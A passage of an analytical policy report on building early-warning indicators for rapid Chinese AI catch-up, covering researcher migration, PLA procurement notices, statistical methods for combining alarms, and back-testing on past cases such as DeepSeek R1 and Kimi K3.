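The flows are also tiny compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki identifies in the United States. The chart shows 12-month averages, presumably of monthly figures, so an average of 26 would come to about 310 people a year.

Migration may be a better indicator for countries that are starting almost from scratch. Saudi Arabia's net gain in 2025 was only 3.1 on the same scale, but it has only about 3,430 authors and inventors, so in relative terms it was gaining people more than seven times as fast as the United States. Unlike China, which can staff a frontier-model team from its own universities, a country with few graduates would have to bring in most of the team from abroad. Outsiders might notice a few dozen well-known researchers arriving within months.

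Publication counts also have gaps. In the AI Index's data for 2024, China accounts for 17.8 per cent of AI publications and the United States for 7.3 per cent, but the country is unknown for 39.3 per cent. The unknown share jumped in a single year, probably because of a change in the records. The data also cover only publications in English. A country's share could easily rise or fall by several percentage points with no change in its research.

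Some of these figures could be available much sooner. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) published author affiliations for every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper during the conference, while The Economist's education histories for a sample of those authors took until March 2026. But even a faster count would describe work finished months earlier and would miss people who have stopped publishing.

Job changes might show up sooner on professional networking sites, since people often update their profiles within weeks of moving. A provider could watch for several members of one specialised team leaving for the same foreign employer, which would be a more specific sign than any national total. However, people who wanted to hide a move could choose not to update their profiles.

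### What military notices reveal

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its tenders and award notices. A tender invites suppliers to bid and shows what a unit wants but does not have enough of. The award notice names the winning bidder, who is supposed to supply it. Both can reveal who is buying restricted chips, as C4ADS found in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions.

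The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has done most of the systematic work on these records. Its 2021 study, *Harnessed Lightning*, used 343 notices of AI contracts awarded between April and November 2020, which CSET later released as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*. CSET estimated that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending roughly as much on AI as the American military. It expected the PLA to invest further in disrupting American information systems and eroding the American lead in undersea warfare.

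The later samples are much larger. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won two or more, so nearly four-fifths of the winners appear only once. This would fit a military that is trying out many suppliers, or one that does not publish its larger contracts.

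The two samples average about 43 award notices a month in 2020 and 119 a month in 2023 and 2024. Some of this increase may come from better collection, a broader definition of AI or a change in what the PLA publishes, so it does not show that Chinese military purchases of AI nearly tripled. A rising count is good evidence of growing demand only if the researchers collect and classify the notices in the same way throughout.

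*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, February 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years. Rescana's *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List From Open Source Supply Chain* puts the number at more than 9,000. The requests cover tools for helping commanders make decisions, improving sensors and combining data from different sources. The difference between the 9,000 requests and the 2,857 awards does not mean that two-thirds of the projects failed, because CSET may have selected the two sets differently, and some awards will have come after 2024 or never have become public.

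A single supplier's record can be more informative than the totals. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons. Others were for tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones quickly and making drone swarms more responsive to changes in radio frequencies. The underwater work fits the direction CSET predicted in 2021, but one contract isn't enough to test that forecast.

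The PLA's public purchase notices are much more specific than a count of chips or researchers. They list the task, and often the unit and the supplier, so a military planner can learn which problems the PLA considers unsolved. But the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, so the public notices are a poor guide to its best systems. They also rarely show whether the supplier delivered anything or whether it worked.

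### Tenders that name a commercial model

Some tenders name the model the buyer wants. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek's models and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. That is very few compared with the thousands of AI requests in CSET's sample. The number of tenders that lead to systems built on DeepSeek is probably higher, because a contractor can use DeepSeek even if the tender doesn't name it.

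Such a tender is also weak evidence that DeepSeek works with the military. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a PLA unit or contractor can run a model on its own servers without the company's help or knowledge. The tender does show that the unit knows about the model and expects someone can adapt it, which is a modest sign of absorptive capacity.

Like a download of DeepSeek, a tender that names the model can give early warning only of its use. A similar tender from an army outside China might be the first public evidence that the army has chosen a foreign open-weight model.

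CSET's two most recent samples cannot show any of this because they end in December 2024, a month before R1 came out. The documents were between one and three years old when Probasco and colleagues published. An agency could avoid most of that delay by reading the notices as they appeared.

CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* also found the PLA seeking advanced chips designed in America and using language models trained on American chips. It concludes that looser export controls would help China's military. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, brought evidence from the tenders to a congressional debate on new restrictions in April 2026. The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants these chips but weaker evidence of how much they would help, since a request doesn't show whether a slower Chinese chip would have been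 enough.

### From an announcement to routine use

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Chinese state arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could support combat operations by itself. The announcement is weak evidence that the Chinese military had adopted the model, because a manufacturer can quickly add a chatbot to a demonstration vehicle and has a strong incentive to mention what was then the most famous Chinese model.

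A purchase is better evidence, because a unit has committed money. But The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that CSET researchers think the PLA, which sets short deadlines in many of its requests, is running fast, fairly cheap experiments and expects small gains to add up. If they are right, many of the projects will probably never reach ordinary units, and an analyst who treated every award as a new military capability would raise a lot of false alarms.

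A trial might leave traces in reports of exercises or in a repeat order from the same unit. Routine use is harder to see from outside. Horowitz's theory suggests looking for new training courses, new specialist posts and changes in who can make decisions, because large organisations find these changes difficult. Procurement records mostly cover spending, and paying for a cheap open-weight model is easier than reorganising to use it.

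Maintenance contracts are a partial exception, because a military unit has little reason to pay for the upkeep of a system it never uses. Shanghai Jiao Tong's 14 contracts were for developing or maintaining AI-related systems. If researchers counted development and maintenance contracts separately, a shift towards maintenance would suggest that experiments were turning into working equipment. By then at least some units would already be using the equipment, but a planner in another country might still have time to prepare before the rest received it.

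This evidence is available only as long as the PLA keeps publishing its procurement notices. A sudden fall in their number could mean that the PLA had cut its spending on AI, or that it was withholding notices because it had realized outsiders were reading them.

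## How are separate signals turned into a warning?

Suppose that in one month Taiwan's server exports to Malaysia double, an American company finds a burst of coordinated queries from a Chinese developer, and a Chinese army unit invites bids for a system built on a new model. Each has a plausible innocent explanation. Officials who reacted to every such sign would raise alarms all year, but if they waited for proof, the capability would probably arrive first.

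Economists had the same difficulty with currency crises, in which investors rush to sell a country's currency. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed a method for turning economic statistics into alarms whose errors anyone can count. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (2000), Edison rebuilt their system at the Federal Reserve and described an early warning system as a precise definition of the event plus a way to predict it.

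### The event and the warning period

The currency researchers built an index that rises when a country's currency loses value or its foreign reserves shrink. Kaminsky and her colleagues counted a crisis whenever the index was more than three standard deviations above the country's average. Edison used 2.5 standard deviations, which gave a list of crises closer to theirs, and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. Edison still found 70 crises in the same 20 countries where the original study found 72, and some of the dates differed.

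For AI, the event could be a Chinese model matching a record-setting American one in less than half the time this has taken on average. Analysts would decide beforehand which index to use and how close the scores must be to count as a match.

Whoever runs the system must also choose a warning period, the time within which the event must follow an alarm. Kaminsky and her colleagues chose 24 months. That would be too long for AI, because American companies have set about ten new records every two years on average. A rapid match to any of them would make the alarm look right, regardless of the capability involved. A period of three to six months would be a fairer test.

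The definition also limits the lead time. Half the average lag is about 107 days, so an alarm on the day an American model comes out can give at most three and a half months' notice of a rapid match. For more notice, officials need alarms based on earlier signs, such as a new data centre. Those signs can point to a country but rarely to a particular capability.

### Four possible outcomes

Kaminsky and her colleagues chose indicators that economic theory linked to crises and that were available monthly for every country. They measured most as the change from a year earlier, which removes seasonal swings. A similar adjustment would help with world trade in AI servers, which has grown so fast that its value sets a new record in many months when nothing unusual has happened.

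The method also compares each country with its own past. If the threshold is set to flag the worst tenth of a country's months, a 9 per cent loss of foreign reserves triggers an alarm in Thailand, but Mexico has to lose almost 50 per cent. Similarly, a tripling of server imports means less in a country that is opening its first data centres than in one that has had them for years.

Once the threshold is in place, every month or quarter falls into one of four groups.

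| | Event follows within the warning period | No event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| **No alarm** | C: miss | D: correct silence |

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of calm periods with an alarm by the share of pre-event periods with one:

Noise-to-signal ratio = [B ÷ (B + D)] ÷ [A ÷ (A + C)]

A perfect indicator has a ratio of zero. A ratio of one means alarms are just as common in calm periods as before events, so the indicator is useless. When Edison extended the study to 28 countries and 91 crises, the ratios ran from 0.26 to 2.7.

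An overvalued exchange rate had the best ratio of any indicator, but it came only 15th when Edison ranked the indicators by the share of crises preceded by at least one alarm. It gave long runs of alarms before some crises and none before many others. A gap between two countries' customs records might behave the same way, giving many alarms before a catch-up that used smuggled chips and none before one that used rented chips.

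### Choosing the threshold

In this invented example, analysts watch ten countries for five years, which gives 200 country-quarters. Ten of those quarters come shortly before an event. The indicator is yearly growth in server imports, and the analysts compare three thresholds. The fractions are averages.

| Threshold (invented) | Pre-event quarters flagged | Calm quarters flagged | Hits | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio |
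|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 8 | 38 | 0.25 |
| Loose | 95% | 50% | 9.5 | 95 | 0.53 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs this trade-off. Each threshold is a point whose height is the share of pre-event quarters flagged and whose distance to the right is the share of calm quarters flagged. Joining the points for all possible thresholds gives the curve. A useless indicator produces a straight diagonal line, because each threshold flags equal shares of pre-event and calm quarters. The better the indicator, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

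The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-event quarter has a higher reading than a randomly chosen calm one. It is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. Analysts can use it to compare indicators, but they still have to pick a threshold.

Kaminsky and her colleagues picked the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. In the invented example that is the strict threshold, which misses half of the pre-event quarters. Edison's results suggest that this method generally favours strict thresholds. Edison searched thresholds from the worst 10 per cent of readings to the worst 20 per cent, and chose 10 per cent, the strictest allowed, for most indicators. Edison also points out that a country with four crises in 300 months has 96 pre-crisis months, but a threshold at the worst 10 per cent can flag only 30 months. Even a perfect indicator would then miss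 more than two-thirds of the pre-crisis months.

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, added the user's preferences. Their working paper for the European Central Bank, which became a journal article in 2011, calculates the loss from an indicator as:

Loss = θ × C ÷ (A + C) + (1 − θ) × B ÷ (B + D)

Here θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on misses, and 1 − θ is the weight on false alarms. Someone with no indicator can either never raise an alarm, for a loss of θ, or always raise one, for a loss of 1 − θ. The indicator's usefulness is the smaller of those two losses minus the indicator's own loss. At the middle threshold with θ at 0.5, the indicator's loss is 0.2, so its usefulness is 0.3.

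Alessi and Detken think most central bankers have a θ below 0.5. A central bank that misses a dangerous boom can still cut interest rates after the crash, but one that ends a harmless boom because of a false alarm will face public anger. By the same reasoning, officials considering a ban on chip exports would have a low θ, and cyber defenders would have a high one.

When events are rare, a θ of 0.5 treats one miss as worse than one false alarm, which is easy to overlook. The formula uses the share of pre-event quarters missed and the share of calm quarters falsely flagged, not the number of each. The invented example has 19 times as many calm quarters as pre-event ones, so at θ = 0.5 one miss is as bad as 19 false alarms.

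It would be simpler to ask officials how many extra false alarms they would accept for one extra hit. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 9.5 false alarms per extra hit, and moving on to the loose one adds 38. An official who would accept only five should choose the strict threshold, and a defender who would accept 50 should choose the loose one.

### Combining two indicators

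At the middle threshold, 8 of the 46 alarms are right. An alarm therefore raises the estimated chance of an event from 5 per cent to 17 per cent, but about five out of six alarms are still false.

The low base rate is the reason. Edison's best indicator had a ratio of 0.26, about as good as the invented indicator's, yet around half of its alarms were right. The 24-month periods before the 91 crises made up as much as a quarter of the months in the data, so an alarm had a good chance of coming before a crisis. Rapid-diffusion events are probably much rarer.

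Suppose the analysts add a second indicator of equal quality and raise an alarm only when both are above their thresholds. If the two are independent, both flag 64 per cent of the pre-event quarters (80 per cent of 80 per cent) and 4 per cent of the calm ones. That gives 6.4 hits and 7.6 false alarms, so 46 per cent of alarms are right. But the system now misses 3.6 of the ten pre-event quarters instead of 2.

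The analysts could instead raise an alarm when either indicator is above its threshold, which would give 9.6 hits and 68.4 false alarms, so only 12 per cent of alarms would be right. Switching from requiring both indicators to using just one adds 19 false alarms for each extra hit, and so does switching from one indicator to "either". Analysts should therefore use the "either" rule if they would accept more than 19 false alarms for an extra hit, and require both indicators if they would accept fewer.

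This calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alarm, the odds of an event are 1 to 19. Each independent alarm multiplies them by four, which is 1 divided by the noise-to-signal ratio. One alarm makes the odds 4 to 19, two make them 16 to 19, and three make them 64 to 19, or 77 per cent. If the first indicator gives an alarm and the second stays silent, the silence divides the odds by four, which returns the chance to 5 per cent. An analyst who counts alarms but ignores silences will therefore overestimate the risk.

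### When two signals have one source

The jump from 17 to 46 per cent depends on the two indicators being independent. In a calm quarter, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same must hold for hits before an event. This condition fails if, in some quarters, the second indicator repeats the first because both draw on the same customs return or news report.

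| Quarters in which the second indicator repeats the first | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| A quarter | 6.8 | 15.2 | 31% |
| Half | 7.2 | 22.8 | 24% |
| All | 8 | 38 | 17% |

If the second indicator repeats the first in half of the quarters, about three-quarters of the gain from adding it disappears. If it always repeats the first, it adds nothing, although an official would still see two alarms.

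In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, describes the hazard of "false confirmation", in which the same information arrives through apparently separate sources that all had one origin. This is common in the evidence on AI chips. Many of the articles about Megaspeed retell one Bloomberg investigation, and the three main estimates of chip smuggling share some of their assumptions about dealers.

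Indicators from separate sources can also give false alarms together if they have a common cause. Buyers rushing to get chips before the American rule due in May 2025 would have raised Taiwan's exports and Malaysia's imports, and perhaps dealers' prices in China, even if no chips were diverted. An AI company's records of suspicious queries would probably not have changed. A customs indicator paired with a distillation indicator is therefore likely to provide stronger evidence than two customs indicators.

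Statistical models can allow for some of this overlap. Kaminsky (1998), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, proposed composite indicators after examining 102 crises in 20 countries. O'Brien and Wosser, in *An Early Warning System for Systemic Banking Crises*, used a logit model, which weights each variable and converts the weighted sum into a probability. If two variables carry the same information, the model need not give both full weight. The model gave more informative signals than any single variable in data on 27 developed economies from 1980 to 2016.

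The weights in a logit model are estimated from past events, however. Since 2023, no Chinese model has matched a record-setting American model in less than half the average time that earlier matches took, so there are no events from which to estimate the weights. For now, they would have to be set by judgement.

### Listing the steps an actor has to take

Intelligence agencies have long had to issue warnings with few past cases to go on. Their method, "indications and warning", starts from what an adversary would need to do. Grabo traces it to the Berlin blockade of the late 1940s, when American analysts began to list the activities that might precede an attack. Each item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. The analysts would ask whether an army was mobilising, moving units out of their bases or requisitioning transport. North Korea's surprise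 attack on the South in June 1950 led to a weekly interagency committee that lasted 25 years.

A similar list for a frontier AI model would include getting or renting chips, finding a building and power, collecting training data, training the model and testing it. The analyst then looks for signs of each step. Necessary steps are the most useful to look for, because their absence is evidence too. A country without access to enough compute, at home or abroad, can't train the model, whatever its leaders announce.

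Grabo found political indicators less dependable than military ones, partly because a country can attack without first taking many political steps. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan avoided political moves that might have revealed its target. Most AI indicators likewise track things a developer can do without, such as distillation, researchers returning from abroad and the publication of its weights. Compute is necessary, but a rented cluster may leave no public trace, and the amount needed for a given capability falls every year. The list of indicators would therefore need regular revision.

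Mobilising an army is also much stronger evidence of intent than a large purchase of AI chips. Grabo argues that countries don't normally make sudden, massive and disruptive preparations during a period of high tension unless they are willing to use force. Buying chips disrupts nothing, and the chips have many commercial uses.

Her advice on record-keeping applies better to AI. She thinks the most accurate warnings tend to come from reviewing weeks or months of information in depth, and she recommends keeping chronologies that include unexplained anomalies. A chronology for Moonshot AI would show heavy traffic to Anthropic's models from May to July 2026, then the announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July. An agency that received Anthropic's figures as they came in could have made its first entry about two months before the announcement.

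### A draft list for AI

The table applies both traditions to the signs of a Chinese catch-up. "Delay" is how long it takes someone to see the sign, and "lead time" is the time from the sign itself to a model's release. Most of the lead times are rough because they come from one or two cases.

| Indicator | Source | Delay | Likely lead time | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cleared for a very large data centre | Satellite images | Weeks | Up to 2 years | The owner will run models there, not train them |
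| Jump in server exports to a third country | Customs records | Weeks | 6–8 months | Local data centres, or stockpiling before a new rule |
| Wider gap between two countries' trade records | Customs records from both | Weeks | Up to 6 months | Trade through another country |
| Large chip order with no site to house it | Seller's orders, land and power records | None for the seller, months for others | 6–8 months | The building is not ready |
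| Coordinated queries aimed at one skill | AI company's logs | Little for the company, months for others | Weeks or months | Other automated use |
| Fast growth in one developer's research team | Author lists | Months | About 7 months for DeepSeek | The whole industry is hiring |
| Army tenders that name a model | Procurement notices | Days | Warns of use only | A cheap trial |

The warning time an indicator gives is its lead time minus the delay in getting the data. If customs data take six weeks to appear, an indicator that relies on them and has a six-month lead time gives four and a half months' warning. Distillation traffic might give an AI company two months' warning but give the public none.

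An analyst should count the second, third and fourth rows as little more than one signal, because one diverted shipment could affect all three. The first row, the fifth row and any one of those three would make a better combined alarm, because satellite images, company logs and trade records go wrong for different reasons.

Nobody has published a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for any of these indicators. Without these rates, the noise-to-signal ratio and Alessi and Detken's formula can't be used to set the thresholds. A reasonable substitute would be to set each threshold so that alarms occur about as often as officials can investigate them.

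### Attaching a response

Grabo considers a warning useless if it stays in the analyst's mind. The decision-maker must know about it and trust it enough to act. In a review of the warning tradition, Proctor (2024) similarly treats a warning as an explicit communication meant to persuade officials and bring them to a decision. Analysts therefore need to settle beforehand who receives a warning and what that person has to decide.

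How drastic the response is should depend on the share of alarms that are correct. With the single invented indicator, officials would respond to almost five false alarms for every correct one. That is tolerable if they only ask a seller where its servers will run, but not if they halt a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. With two independent indicators, false alarms would only slightly outnumber correct ones, which could justify an inspection or a temporary hold on an export licence.

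People disagree about how automatic the response should be. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, caution against "trip wires" that trigger a policy automatically. Their report for the research organisation RAND, which language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, is about when very capable AI will arrive rather than how it spreads. They note that AI systems have passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their meaning when the time comes, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

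Yet the same report recommends explicit triggers for reassessment, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself. The two positions are compatible if an alarm automatically starts a review but does not determine its outcome. For example, named officials might have to meet within ten days and record a decision, even if they decide to do nothing.

Officials may also want more detail than a warning can provide. Wirtz argues that indications and warning fell out of fashion because policymakers came to expect predictions of who would act, where, when and how. Naval analysts did predict this before the Japanese attack on Midway. Judging by the evidence in the table, an AI warning will rarely specify the model or the month. A statement such as "The chance of a rapid match in hacking within six months has risen from 5 to about 20 per cent" is less satisfying, but officials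 can act on it and later check a series of such statements against what happened.

The response also affects the count of errors. If customs officers stop a shipment because of an alarm and no Chinese match follows, a simple tally records a false alarm, even though stopping the shipment may have prevented the match. Grabo argues that governments can rarely prove that a good forecast averted a disaster. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. The four groups are still worth keeping, because nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate without them, but the record should also include what officials did after each alarm and how close the near misses were.

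### Who is watching in 2026

Several organisations already do parts of this work. CAISI and UK AISI test models, and their results are the best public evidence of whether a capability has arrived. But even evaluations as quick as their joint one of Kimi K3 only detect capabilities that have already arrived.

Epoch AI publishes on chip sales, smuggling, data centres, model scores and other indicators, covering more of them than any other publisher. It releases them as separate datasets and articles on different schedules. Readers can compare them, but they have no common warning period or alarm thresholds.

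US intelligence agencies normally publish a joint threat assessment, written in prose, once a year, an interval longer than China's average lag. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI advances quickly. They propose monitoring several leading indicators in real time, which is closer to quantitative finance than to ordinary technology forecasting. They would compare many imperfect signals instead of relying on one, but they do not address how to tell whether the signals are independent, which determines how useful the comparison is.

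Negele and colleagues want the EU to build up its own capacity to follow frontier AI. Their main recommendation is that the President of the European Commission order a report on preparedness, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Such a report could include a design for a monitoring system, but the EU would still have to set up and run the system.

No public body appears to run a system that combines these signals into a warning with a stated probability. Sarma and colleagues credit CAISI, UK AISI, Epoch AI and others with only "aspects" of the evaluation work they want, and they list monitoring infrastructure as something still to be developed. An intelligence agency may have such a system in secret. Axios wrote that China and Japan had got closer faster than the agencies anticipated, which implies that the agencies had at least some expectation.

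The main obstacle is probably access to data rather than the mathematics, because chip sellers, cloud companies and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep the earliest signs private. A government agency could collect monthly figures from all three in confidence and publish only the resulting probability. Outsiders could then check its forecasts against events without seeing any company's records.

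## Can a warning system be tested on so few past cases?

Analysts could get an initial hit rate for these indicators by back-testing them on past events. They pick a date before a known event, give the system only information that was public on that date, and check whether it raises an alarm. They then repeat the test for all the remaining months on record to count false alarms, because a system that always raises an alarm will catch every event.

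A back-test can easily include information that wasn't available at the time. The ECI did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so nobody could have based a warning on it. Anthropic's count of Moonshot's queries between May and July 2026 looks like an excellent warning of Kimi K3, but Anthropic published it in September, about two months after Moonshot announced the model. A back-test for the public therefore can't include such figures, though one for an agency that received them privately could.

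### Three surprises and their earlier signs

R1 and Kimi K3 both caused alarm in the United States, and so did a phone that Huawei began selling in August 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, a generation of manufacturing technology that American export rules had tried to keep SMIC from acquiring. The processor is not an AI system, but a country that can make such chips depends less on imports to train one.

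| Event | Earlier public sign | Date of sign | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's phone chip, 29 August 2023 | A senior SMIC executive writes that the company has finished developing its 7-nanometre process | December 2020 | 32 months |
| | The research firm TechInsights finds a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a machine for mining Bitcoin | July 2022 | 13 months |
| | Research firms tell Reuters to expect a 5G Huawei phone with Chinese-made chips by the end of the year | July 2023 | 7 weeks |
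| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases V2 and credits a growing team | May 2024 | 8 months |
| | DeepSeek previews R1 and says it matches OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests | 20 November 2024 | 2 months |
| | DeepSeek releases V3, the model underneath R1 | 26 December 2024 | 25 days |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI finds to be the most capable Chinese model | November 2025 | 8 months |
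| | Anthropic accuses Moonshot of large-scale distillation | February 2026 | 5 months |
| | Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model | April 2026 | 3 months |

All three cases had public signs, but whether those signs count as warnings depends on the length of the warning period. Suppose the TechInsights finding had triggered an alarm with a 12-month period. That period would have ended in July 2023, about a month before the phone appeared, so the alarm would have counted as false. It would have counted as a hit if the period had been 18 months.

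The Bitcoin chip also makes it unclear what should count as the event. SMIC had some form of the process by July 2022. But a mining chip repeats one small circuit many times and is much simpler than a phone processor, so it was weak evidence that SMIC could make phone processors in quantity. Three weeks after the phone went on sale, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told Congress that she still had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

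The best early sign of R1 was DeepSeek's preview of it. If matching o1-preview on two mathematics tests had been enough, DeepSeek would have caught up with it in 69 days, well under half the usual lag. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that a technical team inside the government could have alerted policymakers to DeepSeek's rise once it was clear to specialists. That seems right for the last two months before R1's release, though IFP made the argument after the release and was campaigning for such a team.

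The signs before Kimi K3 all pointed to the right company, but none could be used to predict when the next improvement would come or how large it would be. CAISI saw "growing depth" in China's AI sector because more of its companies were producing leading models, but an industry-wide trend is little help in predicting a single release.

None of the three cases counts as a rapid-diffusion event if a match has to come in less than half the average time. Huawei's phone appeared about five years after the Taiwanese company TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in volume, and SMIC had been about four years behind on the previous generation. R1 missed the cut-off by six days and Kimi K3 by much more. A system that gave no warning in any of the three cases would therefore have been correct, although people would probably have judged it a failure.

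The cases all involve surprise, which depends on what people expected. We have at least some record of those expectations for Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027. But Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that produces the commercial ranking, placed Kimi K3 below Fable 5, so its release did not contradict the analysts' forecast.

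The result of a back-test also depends on which skill it measures. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages, which by scaling01's count happened 37 days after Fable 5's launch. On the hardest mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was far behind. A back-test could therefore count July 2026 as an event for web design but not for mathematics.

### A catch-up that did not come

A list of famous surprises leaves out the times when people wrongly expected a catch-up. In the months after R1, for example, "everyone was saying: China had caught up," as 80,000 Hours recalls, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

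Besides the mood of investors, an analyst would have had separate signals from models, chips, people and power, all pointing the same way. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for over $16 billion, which IFP said would more than double China's stock of them. DeepSeek's research team had been growing for a year, and China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States.

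OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Chinese developers took 286 days to match it, their longest delay since GPT-4. Almost two years after DeepSeek's R1, 80,000 Hours still puts China about six months behind.

Qian explains why some of these signals misled people. Electricity can't replace advanced chips, and China uses two-thirds of its electricity for industry. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay researchers about an eighth of what American ones do. These are good reasons to give electricity and talent less weight, but Qian was writing in 2026, when it was much easier to see which resources had mattered.

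Even this case is not clearly a false alarm. The US government restricted H20 sales in April 2025, so the alarm may have been right about what the chips would have made possible without the restriction. A six-month alarm starting on the day of R1's release would have expired on 20 July, five days before an Alibaba model matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That match came about four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, slightly too late to count as an event.

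### What a perfect record would prove

Suppose a system had caught five events out of five. If its true chance of catching an event is p, the chance of catching five in a row is p⁵. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.55. A system that misses 45 per cent of events would therefore still have a one in 20 chance of a perfect score, and statisticians say that the data can't rule out such a miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. The general formula is:

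Highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of events, all of them caught.

| Events, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures are limits, not best estimates. If every miss rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after five catches out of five would be one miss in seven, or about 14 per cent. An official deciding whether to rely on the system for something dangerous would still want to know about the 45 per cent limit.

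A longer record will take many years to build. Eight Chinese releases matched American records between September 2024 and July 2026. Even if every one had been an event, collecting 59 events at that rate would take more than 13 years. False-alarm rates are somewhat easier to estimate because most quarters are calm, but 12 quarters without a false alarm would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 22 per cent.

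The formula also assumes that the cases are alike and don't affect each other. A phone chip and two language models are not very alike, and any system designed around R1 would have an unfair advantage when tested on Kimi K3.

### Rules that fit the past too well

People who know how an event turned out tend to think they saw it coming, which is called hindsight bias. In 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. Hindsight bias affects much of the table of signs above, because whoever chose Moonshot's earlier models from a long list of Chinese releases already knew about Kimi K3. In April 2026, DeepSeek or Z.ai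 would have looked like equally good candidates.

Overfitting is the related fault of designing a rule so closely around past cases that it reflects their coincidences. For example, a rule could predict that when a developer's model is the first from China to match an American record, the same developer will produce a surprise within six months. This rule fits both AI cases. DeepSeek's V3 came out 25 days before R1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the first Chinese model to match o3, came out 170 days before Kimi K3.

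But on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, seven Chinese models would have triggered the alarm before Kimi K3 came out. Two of those alarms were right, or three if GLM-5.2, which Axios named in June as the model gaining the most attention, counts as a surprise. The six-month period also looks suspiciously convenient, because with a five-month period the Kimi K2.5 alarm would have expired before Kimi K3 came out.

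A calendar of political and industry events is a less sensible indicator, but it would have done better, with a perfect record on all three cases. Huawei's phone went on sale while Raimondo was visiting China, DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 just before a big AI conference in Shanghai. Such a calendar might help predict when companies choose to publish, but it has nothing to do with what their models can do.

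Such coincidences are easy to find when there are only three events. Suppose analysts try 20 worthless, unrelated rules, each of which raises an alarm at random half the time. Each has a one in eight chance of catching all three events, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 93 per cent. If the rule must also stay silent in one negative case, such as the months after R1, the figure falls to 72 per cent. With four negative cases it is about 15 per cent. Finding more negative cases is therefore worth a good deal of effort, and analysts can look for them in the historical record without waiting for new events.

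### Writing the forecast down first

The alternative is to publish forecasts with dates and probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known, since nobody can fit a rule to events that haven't happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

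A warning system for rare events has to beat a forecaster who always states the base rate. If events follow 5 per cent of quarters, someone who says "5 per cent" every time will average a score below 0.05 without knowing anything about chips or models.

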